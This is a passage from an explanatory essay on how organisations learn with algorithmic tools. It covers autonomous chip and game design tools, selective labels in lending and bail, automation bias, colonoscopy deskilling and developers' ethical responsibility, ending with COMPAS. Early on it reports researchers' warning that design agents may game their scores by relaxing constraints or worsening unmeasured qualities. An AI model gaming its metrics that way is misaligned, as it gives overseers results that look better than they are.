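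Another group of agents produces layouts directly. Ghose and colleagues compared one agent's layouts for two chip designs with human layouts and those of three automated tools. The agent's layouts had the best timing. On one design, the total delay of late signals was 32.7 nanoseconds, compared with 46.8 for the human layout. On the other, it was 139.7 nanoseconds, compared with 321.9. But two commercial tools needed less wire, and two designs are too few to show how well the agent would do in general.

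The agents that tune parameters carry out loop 2a, and those that edit code do the rewriting in loop 3. But loop 3 also involves learning. When the developers in the earlier chip case rewrote a tool, they had learned something about the designers' assumptions. An agent that keeps a change because it shortens the wiring also changes the tool's model, but the people who use the tool may learn nothing about that model.

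Ghose and colleagues recognise that a better measurement doesn't justify a change by itself, since the new code may behave unsafely. Their system for large code changes must plan before it edits anything, and for some changes it must also supply a property that software can formally prove. They warn that agents may find superficial ways to score well, such as relaxing a constraint or worsening something that nobody measures. No current system combines tuning, rewriting and layout in one process, and the layout agent works from principles that people wrote down. Still, the claim that people must frame, evaluate and adjust now has to be narrowed. Agents can do much of that work, but people have to decide what counts as an improvement and check that the measurements capture it.

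### An older meaning of triple-loop learning

Management writers were already using the term "triple-loop learning" in the 1990s, but with a different meaning. Simon Fraser University's *Triple Loop Learning* explains the older idea through three questions: "Are we doing things right?" (single-loop), "Are we doing the right things?" (double-loop) and "How do we know what is right?" (triple-loop). The last question concerns an organisation's values, beliefs and purpose, and the answer may change its mission or identity.

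At a games company, adding water to a road formula would belong to loop 3 in the scheme for autonomous tools. In the older sense, triple-loop learning might mean asking why the company makes games at all. A team can become very good at either kind of learning without attempting the other.

*The origins and conceptualizations of 'triple-loop' learning* (Tosey, Visser and Saunders, 2012) critically reviewed the older literature and found that its accounts of triple-loop learning lacked empirical support. It distinguished three meanings of the term, which *The Ever-Changing Personality* (Fahrenbach and Kragulj, 2019) summarises.

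| Meaning | What changes |
|---|---|
| A level beyond double-loop learning | Something supposedly deeper than the goals and values that double-loop learning revises |
| Deutero-learning, or learning to learn | The way people carry out single-loop and double-loop learning |
| Learning III, from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson | A person's character or sense of self |

Argyris and his co-author Donald Schön never used the term "triple-loop learning", although several later writers claimed them as an inspiration. According to Fahrenbach and Kragulj, Tosey and colleagues also question whether there is anything beyond double-loop learning, since it already includes changes to an organisation's governing goals and values. Bateson's version does describe something different, but it is rare. Examples include religious conversion and recovery from alcoholism, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent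 would be for a company.

The problem extends to the whole field. *Levels of learning* (Visser, Chiva and Tosey, 2018) lists 20 schemes of learning levels since 1963 and describes the field as rich in concepts but poor in empirical research. (Visser and Tosey also worked on the 2012 review, so this isn't an independent verdict.) *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Auqui and Furlan, 2023), a review of 128 studies, concludes that even double-loop learning has had only a superficial influence on research and practice. It attributes this to the concept's complex definition and the difficulty of putting it into practice.

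Seidel and colleagues avoid some of these problems because a tool's model is easier to locate than an organisation's identity. People can test a tool and sometimes read its code. But loop 3 may not be a higher level of learning either. It looks more like double-loop learning applied to the tool as well as to the designer. Argyris's thermostat was already a machine with a program, and asking whether that program was right was double-loop learning. Seidel and colleagues add a second program, since the designer's assumptions and the tool's can each be wrong and can also conflict.

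Tosey and colleagues caution against assuming that higher levels of learning are better, and their caution is also useful for autonomous tools. Rewriting a tool may affect every later design by everyone who uses it, including people who were happy with the old version, while a new parameter value affects one design and is easy to undo. Changing the parameters is therefore usually the better choice if it solves the problem.

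The older literature also addresses power, which the newer scheme largely leaves out. Flood and Romm (2018), in *A systemic approach to processes of power in learning organizations*, make power central to their version of triple-loop learning. *Triple loop learning and the politics of systems practice* describes how people who control money or have expert authority can impose their own idea of what is right. Seidel and colleagues write of aligning and reconciling mental models, as if people mainly needed to understand each other. But a tool's developers, users and managers may understand each other perfectly and still want different things, and the three loops provide no way to decide whose model should change.

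### Whether loop 3 can close when a tool is unknowable

Loop 3 also assumes that people can learn how their tools work. In *The unknowability of autonomous tools and the liminal experience of their use*, Zhang, Yoo, Lyytinen and Lindberg (2021) argue that people cannot do this for some tools. Kalle Lyytinen and Aron Lindberg had also worked on the triple-loop article.

Zhang and colleagues studied chip designers at one of the world's largest semiconductor manufacturers and compared traditional tools with autonomous ones. Designers using the traditional tools knew what outputs their inputs would produce, whereas the autonomous tools continually surprised their users. Zhang and colleagues claim that people can neither predict an autonomous tool's output nor account for it afterwards. Earlier theories assumed that people could sometimes predict a technology's output and could always account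 for it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call the experience of using autonomous tools liminal, or in-between, because it remains ambiguous and the design moves forward along several paths at once.

If they are right, loop 3 cannot close in the strong sense of making the designer's understanding match the tool's model. Seidel and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the limits of human cognition prevent a complete match in the Adobe case and that, increasingly, neither programmers nor designers understand how their decisions affect what a tool can do.

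However, a designer's surprise shows only that she didn't know something, not that nobody could. The developer of a genetic algorithm can usually record every step of a search and repeat it exactly by reusing the sequence of random numbers. That makes the output traceable, although a record of thousands of small selections may not give the designer a reason she can use in the next project.

A weaker kind of knowledge is still possible, because people can study how a tool behaves over many runs even if they can't predict or explain a single one. Suppose a designer runs a tool on 200 varied problems and it never breaks a certain spacing rule. If the tool breaks the rule with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing no violations in 200 independent runs is

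$$(1-p)^{200},$$

which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1.5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that violations are rarer than that. To show in the same way that they are rarer than one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 runs without a violation.

These figures hold only if future problems resemble the ones in the test and the tool stays the same. A tool that learns from feedback changes, so loop 2b can undo some of the progress people make in loop 3. Each time the tool updates its model, part of what people have learned about it may become outdated. A team can limit this by allowing updates only at set times and repeating its tests after each one, but the tool then adapts more slowly.

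How a team repairs a tool depends on how the tool works. *Artificial Intelligence and Video Game Creation* (Seidel, Berente and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes symbolic tools, which apply explicit rules, from connectionist ones, which use neural networks. A programmer could find the missing water term by reading the road formula. A large neural network has no such formula, so the team would have to discover the gap through testing and try to close it by retraining. The Atari researchers similarly noticed what kinds of games their system played badly and changed how it trained. They could test whether its scores improved without fully understanding what the network had learned.

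For chips and games, this partial understanding is often enough. Designers can inspect a layout before anyone uses it, and they may welcome surprises, which are sometimes better than what they had planned. If the Ubisoft team found a road in a river, it could change the tool and look at the new map the next morning.

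## Whether the triple loop works for decisions about people

A chip designer who dislikes a layout can discard it and run the tool again. Seidel and colleagues point out that autonomous tools leave more room for experiment because they allow more rounds of design. A court can't rerun a detention, and a patient whose cancer was missed can't recover the months lost before diagnosis. People who use algorithms for such decisions still need to learn about their results, their own way of working and the model inside the tool, as the three loops require. But courts, hospitals and benefits offices often lack the information or powers that each loop depends on.

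### What a trading desk has

In *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, Sturm (2023) studied a securities trading desk at a company he calls AllGI. The desk is a clearer example than the chip and game cases of a tool improving through its users' feedback. Its software carries out orders by choosing among 22 trading algorithms. The company's traders chose those algorithms and the four market features the software considers. The software learned from 5,493 of its own trades and about a thousand of the traders'.

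AllGI then began to show traders the software's recommendation for each new order. The traders' choices matched what the software would have recommended in 5.3% of trades in the 56 working days before this change, and in 34.0% in the 40 days after it. The combined performance of traders and software rose significantly, although neither did better than the other on average. After retraining on the traders' choices, the software changed some of its recommendations and began to suggest additional algorithms. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, so a change in the market could explain some of the gain.

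AllGI could learn this way because it made thousands of trades, it scored each one against a benchmark price, and the losses from bad trades were financial. Even so, the software faced a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines who learns only about the machine she plays. Someone has to try another trading algorithm to find out whether it would do better. Failed experiments can cost AllGI several million euros in total, but in lending, bail or medicine, part of the harm falls on the person the decision is about. Sturm leaves open whether the same learning would occur in health care or the public sector.

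### Outcomes that the decision hides

Loop 1 needs results that people can see. Many decisions about people also determine whose results anyone sees. This problem is known as selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a model. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 loan applications, accept 600 and refuse 400.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and repaid | 570 | 570 |
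| Accepted, and defaulted | 30 | 30 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 240 | 40 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 160 | 360 |
| Share of all 1,000 decisions that were right | 73% | 93% |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 30% | 7% |

The banks' records are identical because neither bank observes the third and fourth rows. Each sees that 95% of its borrowers repaid and may conclude that its algorithm works well. Bank A could keep refusing almost a third of its good applicants for years, even if it studied its loan book carefully.

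Bail decisions have the same structure, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date or prove that he would have kept it. Green and Chen had to build their risk score from data on defendants whom courts had released, so it includes no outcomes for those whom judges considered too risky to release. In welfare fraud detection, the hidden errors are false negatives, which are fraudulent claims that nobody investigates.

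A reviewer who overrides the algorithm reveals some of the missing outcomes, but those outcomes can be misleading. Suppose a loan officer at Bank A approves 40 of the 400 refused applicants because each has shown her a new employment contract, and 36 of them repay. That 90% repayment rate is a poor guide to the other 360, who had no contract to show. If the bank retrained its algorithm on these 40 without recording the contracts, the algorithm would overestimate the chance of repayment for everyone whose recorded data resembled theirs.

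Even visible outcomes may arrive too late to evaluate the version in use. Doctors find many missed cancers only in the two years after screening. Pieper and Gleasure studied a chest X-ray product whose developer updated it twice a year, so the results of a two-year follow-up would apply to a version four updates old.

### Feedback that comes from earlier decisions

Loop 2 goes wrong when the feedback is a record of what the organisation did before. For example, a benefits office might have 10,000 claims in its northern district and 10,000 in its southern one, with errors in 5% of the claims in each. The office has always been more suspicious of the north, so it checks 800 claims there and finds 40 errors, while in the south it checks 200 and finds 10.

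If a developer trains a model on these records and treats unchecked claims as correct, the model will learn that northern claims are four times as likely to contain an error. If the office then distributes its next 1,000 checks in proportion to the model's scores, it will again find 40 errors from 800 checks in the north and 10 from 200 in the south, which will seem to confirm the scores. An analyst could expose the mistake by dividing errors by checks, which gives 5% in both districts. This comparison works only if officials chose claims for checking in much the same way in each district.

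Reviewers' decisions cause a similar problem when they become the standard for judging the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 30 of these and approve everything else. The algorithm's output then matches the reviewed decisions in 970 cases, so anyone who treats those decisions as the truth will report an accuracy of 97% instead of 90%. The less attentive the reviewers are, the better the algorithm appears to perform. Retraining it on the reviewed decisions would teach it the 30 corrections along with 70 of its own mistakes.

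This could be a serious problem where automation bias is strong. If a developer had trained the AI on the ratings of the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, about four in five labels would have been wrong for the images the AI had got wrong, which were the ones it needed to learn from. AllGI's software also learned from human choices, but it recorded how well each trade performed, so it didn't have to treat a choice as right just because a trader had made it.

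### When experts disagree about the right answer

Sometimes no outcome will show whether a decision was right, and an expert's judgement has to serve as the ground truth. This limits what an audit can show. If an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a perfect algorithm will appear to be wrong in 10% of cases, while one that copies all her mistakes will appear perfect.

A panel is better. If three experts are each right with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

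$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q),$$

which is 97.2% when $q$ is 0.9. But experts who trained at the same hospital probably share some blind spots, and in that case the panel adds less than the formula suggests.

The formula also assumes that a right answer exists. Whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs is a question of fact, even if doctors disagree about a faint image. But whether a claimant is fit for work, or a home is safe enough for a child, depends partly on the meaning of "fit" and "safe enough". Two social workers may agree on every fact about a family and still reach different conclusions. A majority vote would then record the more common standard, and an algorithm trained on those votes would apply it to every family, even though no one had justified it. Someone in charge has to set the standard, as with the tutors who disagreed about what makes a good hint, and may need to change the official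 definition before anyone changes the algorithm.

### Doctors who get used to the tool

Loop 3 requires people who understand the task well enough to notice when the tool's model is wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether using AI weakens that ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that may become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

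At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. For a randomised trial, it then switched on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre so that doctors could get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

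| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on such software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

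A heavier workload is another plausible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The same doctors went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. They may have had less time for each patient, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The extra patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

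The harm to patients is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. The measure is also open to dispute because it leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth. Budzyń and colleagues excluded them to match the studies that linked detection rates to later cancer, but they also cite Dutch research that links the detection of these lesions to later cancer.

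"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to lose their skill within three months, but their attention could slip that fast and might recover as quickly. Nobody tested whether the rate rose again once the software was gone. The study therefore gives a good reason to look for the effect elsewhere, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

If the effect is real, it makes the evidence on whether AI helps harder to interpret. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in more examinations with AI than without it over the same months (25.3% against 22.4%), but in fewer than before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that doctors working without AI in such trials may have done worse than usual because they were already used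 to it. A fall as large as the Polish one would account for most of that gain. But the Polish data don't establish that a similar fall happened in the other trials, and many of their doctors may have had little earlier contact with AI.

When experts lose their skills, their organisation has fewer people who can establish a ground truth or notice that the tool has overlooked something. Sturm makes a related argument about AllGI, whose software could explore only the 22 algorithms and four market features that the traders had given it. He argues that the traders have to keep trading to learn which other algorithms and market conditions matter.

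### Tools that belong to someone else

Seidel and colleagues note that changing a tool's model means changing its algorithm. Most hospitals and public offices can't do that to software they have bought. The developer may keep the code and training data secret, and the contract may give the customer no right to test the system or to be told when it changes. Outside suppliers are common in industry too. For *Beyond human-in-the-loop*, Hao, Demir and Eyers interviewed 28 people at nine leading firms about AI in supply chains. Their study includes external algorithm providers because some organisations depend on them.

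A deployer can still change many things around the algorithm, including the threshold, the cases it is given, the other records staff check, and what happens before a decision takes effect. The deployer can also test the software on cases with known answers, but only the developer can correct the mistakes these tests reveal.

Central control can make rare mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the software makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 images. A hospital that reads 20,000 images a year will see it about twice and may dismiss it, while a developer with 50 such customers could collect 100 examples. This works only if the customers report the mistake. The developer may also have little reason to fix an error that affects one hospital's unusual patients, especially if the fix makes the software slightly worse for everyone else.

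A secret model isn't always worse for its user. In the experiments reported in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025), high-ability participants did best with black-box AI, which does not show how it reaches its answers. They had less need to learn from the AI, and hiding its reasoning countered their tendency to dismiss good advice. The experiments measured task performance, which loop 3 does not guarantee and may not need. An expert can make better decisions by following a black box and still have nothing to tell its developer when it goes wrong.

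### What simulations of joint learning assume

Field evidence on how organisations learn with algorithms is scarce. *AI-human learning systems* (2025) observes that research has focused on how AI affects individuals' performance of isolated tasks, which is a poor guide to its indirect and longer-term effects on an organisation. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reviews 22 papers on mutual learning between people and AI and finds that most of the firms in those papers at best correct individual AI errors and do not redesign how people and AI work together. None of the papers measures whether a firm as a whole has the structures to learn. Some researchers therefore use simulations.

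In 2021, Sturm and seven co-authors published a set of simulations, summarised in his dissertation, in which people and machine-learning systems both add to what an organisation knows. The simulations extend a 1991 model by the organisational theorist James March. In March's model, reality is a list of facts, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and every member of the organisation has either a belief or no opinion about each one. The organisation also has a shared set of beliefs, called the code. Members gradually adopt beliefs from the code, and the code is updated from the beliefs of members whose beliefs match more of the facts than the code does. If everyone adopts the code too quickly, the organisation keeps its early mistakes because nobody is left to contradict them.

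Sturm and his co-authors varied how well the machine-learning systems could learn at the start, how intensively people reconfigured them, and whether the people mainly explored new ideas or exploited what they already knew. They also tested turbulent environments, in which the facts change.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The systems learn well from the start | The organisation needs less human exploration |
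| The systems learn poorly at first, and people exploit | Reconfiguration helps, but each increase helps less |
| The systems learn poorly at first, and people explore | Reconfiguration helps, and each increase helps more |
| The systems learn well, and people exploit | The benefit of reconfiguration shrinks as it intensifies |
| The systems learn well, and people explore | Moderate reconfiguration is best, and more does harm |
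| The environment is turbulent | The organisation needs human exploration and must quickly turn good beliefs into shared knowledge |

People who are still experimenting may pass untested ideas to a system that was already doing well, which would explain the harm in the fifth row. Sturm and his co-authors conclude that organisations should never take people completely out of the loop, and that reconfiguring the systems requires subject experts as well as the IT department.

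Other models support different ways of combining human and AI learners. Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues simulated people working with artificial assistants and found that organisations performed best when people and assistants influenced each other's learning equally. In further simulations, where people and AI also act for the organisation, they found that the best arrangement depends largely on how the people learn.

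March's framework assumes feedback that decisions about people often lack. The organisational code can learn from members who know more than it does only because the model identifies them by comparing their beliefs with a reality the programmer has specified. To learn in the same way, a benefits office would need to know which of its officials are right about claims that nobody ever checks. Wrong beliefs in the simulation also harm no one, so an arrangement that ends with the most knowledge can count as the best even if it makes many mistakes on the way. The results are useful for thinking about how knowledge spreads once feedback exists, but they do not show that a court or hospital would get that feedback.

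### Getting the missing feedback, and what it costs

A bank can discover its hidden errors by lending to a random sample of the applicants its algorithm refuses. If each bank in the example lent to 40 of its 400 refused applicants, about 24 would repay at Bank A and about 4 at Bank B, a large enough difference to tell the two situations apart. Using the earlier lending figures (a gain of £10 on a good loan, a loss of £90 on a bad one and a gain of £2 from using the money elsewhere), the test would cost Bank A about £1,280 and Bank B about £3,280. It would also leave about 16 borrowers at Bank A and 36 at Bank B with a debt they could not repay.

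Lending to all 400 applicants would still be unprofitable for Bank A, because their 60% chance of repayment is far below the 92% it needs. The test would benefit applicants only if it helped the bank recognise some of the 240 good borrowers among them.

An organisation can sometimes learn from differences between its staff without running an experiment. Suppose a bank assigns similar applicants to two loan officers by chance, 1,000 to each. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 30 default, and the lenient one approves 700, of whom 50 default. His 100 extra loans led to 20 extra defaults, so about 80% of those borrowers repaid. This comparison costs the bank nothing extra, but it assumes that he would approve everyone she would, and it can't be used to estimate how many of the applicants both would refuse would repay.

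Random checks also work on claims that an algorithm has not flagged. But when errors are rare, an office has to investigate many blameless people for each error it finds.

When outcomes are never observed, the best available test is often a blind audit, in which a second expert sees neither the algorithm's output nor the first reviewer's answer. Auditing 500 cases at 20 minutes each takes about 167 hours. The audit would expose the false 97% accuracy in the earlier example, because the second expert would have no reason to repeat the algorithm's mistakes. It wouldn't show whether a refused borrower would have repaid, and someone would have to resolve the disagreements it finds.

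A staged trial, in which some sites adopt the system before others, can show whether the whole arrangement improves results. The Polish study suggests a refinement. Its centres alternated between days with and without AI, so the same doctors worked under both conditions, and any habits they formed with the software could carry over to the other days. A trial could avoid this by assigning whole clinics at random. That requires more patients, because patients at one clinic tend to have similar results. The required number grows by a factor of

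$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per clinic and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are. With 500 patients per clinic and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many patients. Later sites also have to wait for a system that may turn out to be better, and the findings apply only if the organisation then adopts the procedure it tested, which HMRC did not do after its pilot.

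Regular practice without the tool may not be enough to preserve people's skill. In the second period, the Polish doctors carried out 648 of the 1,382 examinations with the AI off, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. Doctors might benefit more from recorded examinations with known answers, which would show them what they had missed without putting a patient at risk, but this would also need testing. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

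### Who agrees to be learned from

All these remedies use people's cases to improve decisions about other people. In Poland, patients in the colonoscopy trial did not have to give consent, on the grounds that the software was a routinely approved, minimally invasive device and that the trial studied how to improve cancer screening as a health service. The software also switched on and off automatically for patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening. The researchers considered this ethical because colonoscopy with and without AI were both part of normal care.

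Their own findings weaken that argument. If using the software made doctors worse at working without it, patients seen on days without AI received poorer care than they would have a few months earlier. The researchers could not have known this in advance, so the decision may have been reasonable. A new trial of this kind would need to monitor doctors' unaided performance from the start and have a rule for stopping if it fell.

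If the organisation asks everyone for consent, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and it would then again learn about an unrepresentative group. Consent also means little when someone depends on the decision. A claimant who needs her benefit this week is unlikely to refuse a request from the office that pays it.

One safeguard is to randomise decisions only in the person's favour, so that a bank may lend at random to applicants it would have refused but never refuse at random those it would have accepted. This protects applicants better than it protects others. A court that released some high-risk defendants at random would learn how many of them reoffend, but the victims of those who did would be harmed as a result of the test. An independent body should therefore approve such tests, and the organisation should tell the public that it runs them, even where asking each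 person for consent would defeat the purpose.

These systems also learn from the staff who use them. AllGI's software turned individual traders' experience into advice for their colleagues, and a radiologist who reports errors in commercial software helps improve a product that her hospital then pays for. AllGI at least paid its traders bonuses for better performance. A hospital that requires its doctors to work with AI may also put at risk a skill they would need if their next job were at a hospital without the software.

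## The argument that designers answer for ethical consequences

An organisation may know exactly how its algorithm goes wrong and still be unable to fix it, because only the developer can change the software. Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist then at George Washington University, argued in two articles of 2019 that developers therefore answer for more than accuracy. Her argument has five steps:

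1. Algorithms carry values, because their designers prefer some outcomes to others.
2. Every way of making decisions, with or without an algorithm, produces mistakes.
3. A mistake need not be unethical, but leaving mistakes ungoverned is.
4. An algorithm's design settles who can identify, judge and correct its mistakes.
5. A developer whose design prevents other people from doing this therefore takes on responsibility for the mistakes.

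The third step is about intention. People can often excuse a mistake by pointing out that it was unintentional, but they can't excuse a failure to look for mistakes in the same way, because somebody decided how much checking there would be.

Martin illustrates the fourth step with a factory where staff normally check products for flaws before they ship, judge whether the flaws are within an acceptable range, and send bad items to be fixed. An engineer could instead build a machine that glues on the shipping label and sends the product straight out. The inspectors would then have no chance to check it, even though nobody had told them to stop.

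### Where the values come from

Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019) argue in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology* that technologies give abstract values a material form by making some actions easier than others. They trace bias in algorithms to the design, the training data and the setting in which people use the system. In their view, trying to produce a "clean" algorithm is a mistake because it encourages the belief that technology can be neutral.

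*Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) describes two algorithms that a large French telecommunications company, given the name Digix, developed in 2016 and 2017. One suggested training courses to employees, and the other ranked job applicants' CVs. The company's lawyers wanted to leave gender out of the data to avoid direct discrimination, while its data scientists wanted to include it so that they could detect and correct bias already in the records. The lawyers and the human resources staff prevailed. Both sides were defending a reasonable idea of fairness, and the company could not have built the software without choosing between them.

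This supports the first step, but that step alone doesn't establish much. A road layout also makes some actions easier than others, but we don't hold its planner responsible for every journey. The later steps are needed to explain why responsibility follows from this particular kind of design choice.

### Mistakes in the result and mistakes in the process

Martin calls false positives and false negatives category mistakes, since they put someone in the wrong category. A process mistake is an improper way of reaching a decision, whatever the result. Her examples include rating a defendant's risk partly by his father's criminal record and considering a candidate's marital status when deciding on a promotion.

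Greater accuracy can't correct a process mistake, such as holding a father's record against his son. The record might improve the prediction, but using it would still be wrong. An audit that only compares outputs with the right answers will miss such mistakes, so someone must also examine which factors the algorithm uses. This is harder with machine learning, because the algorithm may pick up an improper factor that nobody deliberately gave it.

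After people find a mistake, they have to judge how much it matters. Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse differs between cancer screening and criminal trials, and in hiring it changes from one stage to the next. Martin observes that firms fear hiring the wrong person but benefit from being generous about whom they interview, partly because this brings in a more diverse group.

Some invented figures show how far apart the two stages can be. Suppose a firm gains £20,000 from a good hire and loses £30,000 on a bad one. If $p$ is the chance that a candidate is good, hiring on the algorithm's prediction alone pays only if

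$$20{,}000\,p > 30{,}000\,(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above 60%. But if a £500 interview reliably separates good candidates from bad ones, and the firm has enough vacancies, it should interview anyone for whom $20{,}000\,p > 500$, which means anyone above 2.5%. A developer who builds in a single cut-off for both stages has got at least one of them badly wrong.

Judging an algorithm's mistakes also requires asking who they harm, since an algorithm with a low overall error rate may make most of its errors about one group. Correcting a mistake involves both changing the decision and keeping the wrong one out of the next version's training data.

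### Social embeddedness and reflection

Martin proposes two features that would let people do these tasks. Social embeddedness puts an output in context. A judge might compare a defendant's score with those of others who committed the same crime, or change an input and see how the score changes. If adding one old arrest raises the score from 4 to 8, the judge learns that the score depends heavily on that arrest and can check whether the record is right.

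Reflection is the ability to return to an output later, question it and correct the process. Martin's example is a firm that uses an algorithm to sift job applicants and never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. She cites Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, for the point that Amazon does find its false negatives when it wants to keep customers, so the difficulty isn't always technical.

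Combining the two features gives four kinds of design.

| | Little social embeddedness | Much social embeddedness |
|---|---|---|
| **Much reflection** | Users could correct mistakes but can't easily find or assess them. The algorithm seems of little use. | Users can find, assess and correct mistakes. They see the algorithm as fallible, and most of the responsibility moves to them. |
| **Little reflection** | Users can do none of these things. They see a black box, and the developer bears most of the responsibility. | Users can find and assess mistakes but can't correct the process. The algorithm again seems of little use. |

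Martin doesn't assign responsibility in the two mixed cases. Her principle suggests responsibility should follow the task, so that a developer who lets users see mistakes but not correct them is responsible for the mistakes that persist. Users would then be responsible for failing to report what they saw, or for continuing to act on outputs they knew were wrong.

### Why the duty falls on developers

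The most persuasive of Martin's three reasons for placing this duty on developers is that others may be unable to add a way to find and fix mistakes if the developers don't build one in. She compares their duty to a doctor's duty to give aid. She also argues that a firm that sells an algorithm to courts or universities chooses to join their community and must respect its norms. A company that wants to keep its methods secret shouldn't sell to institutions that depend on due process.

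Martin's remaining reason is about what makes a good developer. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, and Martin extends this to people who write algorithms. This argument is less convincing on its own, because a developer who thinks the job ends with accurate code will reject her description of the job.

Individual engineers often can't make these choices. In the symposium introduction, Martin and her co-authors place the responsibility on firms, because firms control most design decisions and because few outside bodies examined new digital technologies at the time. Growing regulation weakens the second reason but not the first, since a regulator can prohibit a bad design but the firm still chooses among the designs that remain.

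A developer might object that nobody chose to make a neural network hard to understand. Martin thinks such opacity is rarely justifiable, and warns that companies have long used "it's complicated" to hide wrongdoing. She could add that even when no one can explain why a network gave a particular answer, a developer can still do much of what she asks for, such as showing how similar cases came out, reporting error rates by group and providing a way to reopen a case.

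### How large a role an algorithm should have

Martin wants people to govern some algorithms more closely than others. Her threshold model has one axis for the importance of a decision to society and another for the size of the algorithm's role. The threshold slopes downward, so the more important the decision, the smaller the role an algorithm may have. Software can choose where to put a cereal advertisement, but decisions about prison, health care, education or credit need people who can understand and challenge the output.

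In this model, the role of software doesn't depend on its type. A simple formula that nobody is allowed to question has a larger role than a neural network whose output a doctor can disregard. Her example of an acceptable arrangement is IBM's Watson, which doctors could consult about a diagnosis while making the decision themselves.

The model has no units, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular algorithm is just above or just below the line. It is more useful for describing how an acceptable arrangement can become unacceptable, either because the algorithm's role grows or because the decision becomes more important. Martin illustrates these two possibilities with COMPAS and Facebook.

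### COMPAS in the courtroom

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin decision, describes how COMPAS came to be used at a sentencing hearing.

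Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high COMPAS scores on all three scales and a warning that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison anyone. The prosecutor asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

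Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the tool weighed its factors. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report, including the number of times he had been arrested, listed as 12, but he couldn't find out how one fewer arrest would have changed the result. His expert witness said the court didn't know which population the tool had compared him with.

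Martin concludes that COMPAS had too large a role in so important a decision, and that its design included neither social embeddedness nor reflection. She also calls its results biased against black defendants. The news organisation ProPublica analysed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and white defendants as low-risk more often than black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

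People can disagree about such a finding even when they accept the same figures. In the invented example below, 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores reoffend in every group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 360 | 120 |
| High score, don't reoffend | 240 | 80 |
| Low score, reoffend | 80 | 160 |
| Low score, don't reoffend | 320 | 640 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 43% | 11% |
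| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 18% | 57% |

A developer can truthfully say that a high score means the same thing in both groups. A defendant from group A who would never have reoffended can truthfully say that he was almost four times as likely to get one as his counterpart in group B. The difference arises because more people in group A reoffend, and changing the cut-off separately for each group would remove it only by making the same score lead to different treatment. Somebody has to choose, which is what Martin means when she says that algorithms carry values. (COMPAS may not meet even the developer's standard, since the Wisconsin court cites studies suggesting that it predicts reoffending better for white offenders than for black ones.)

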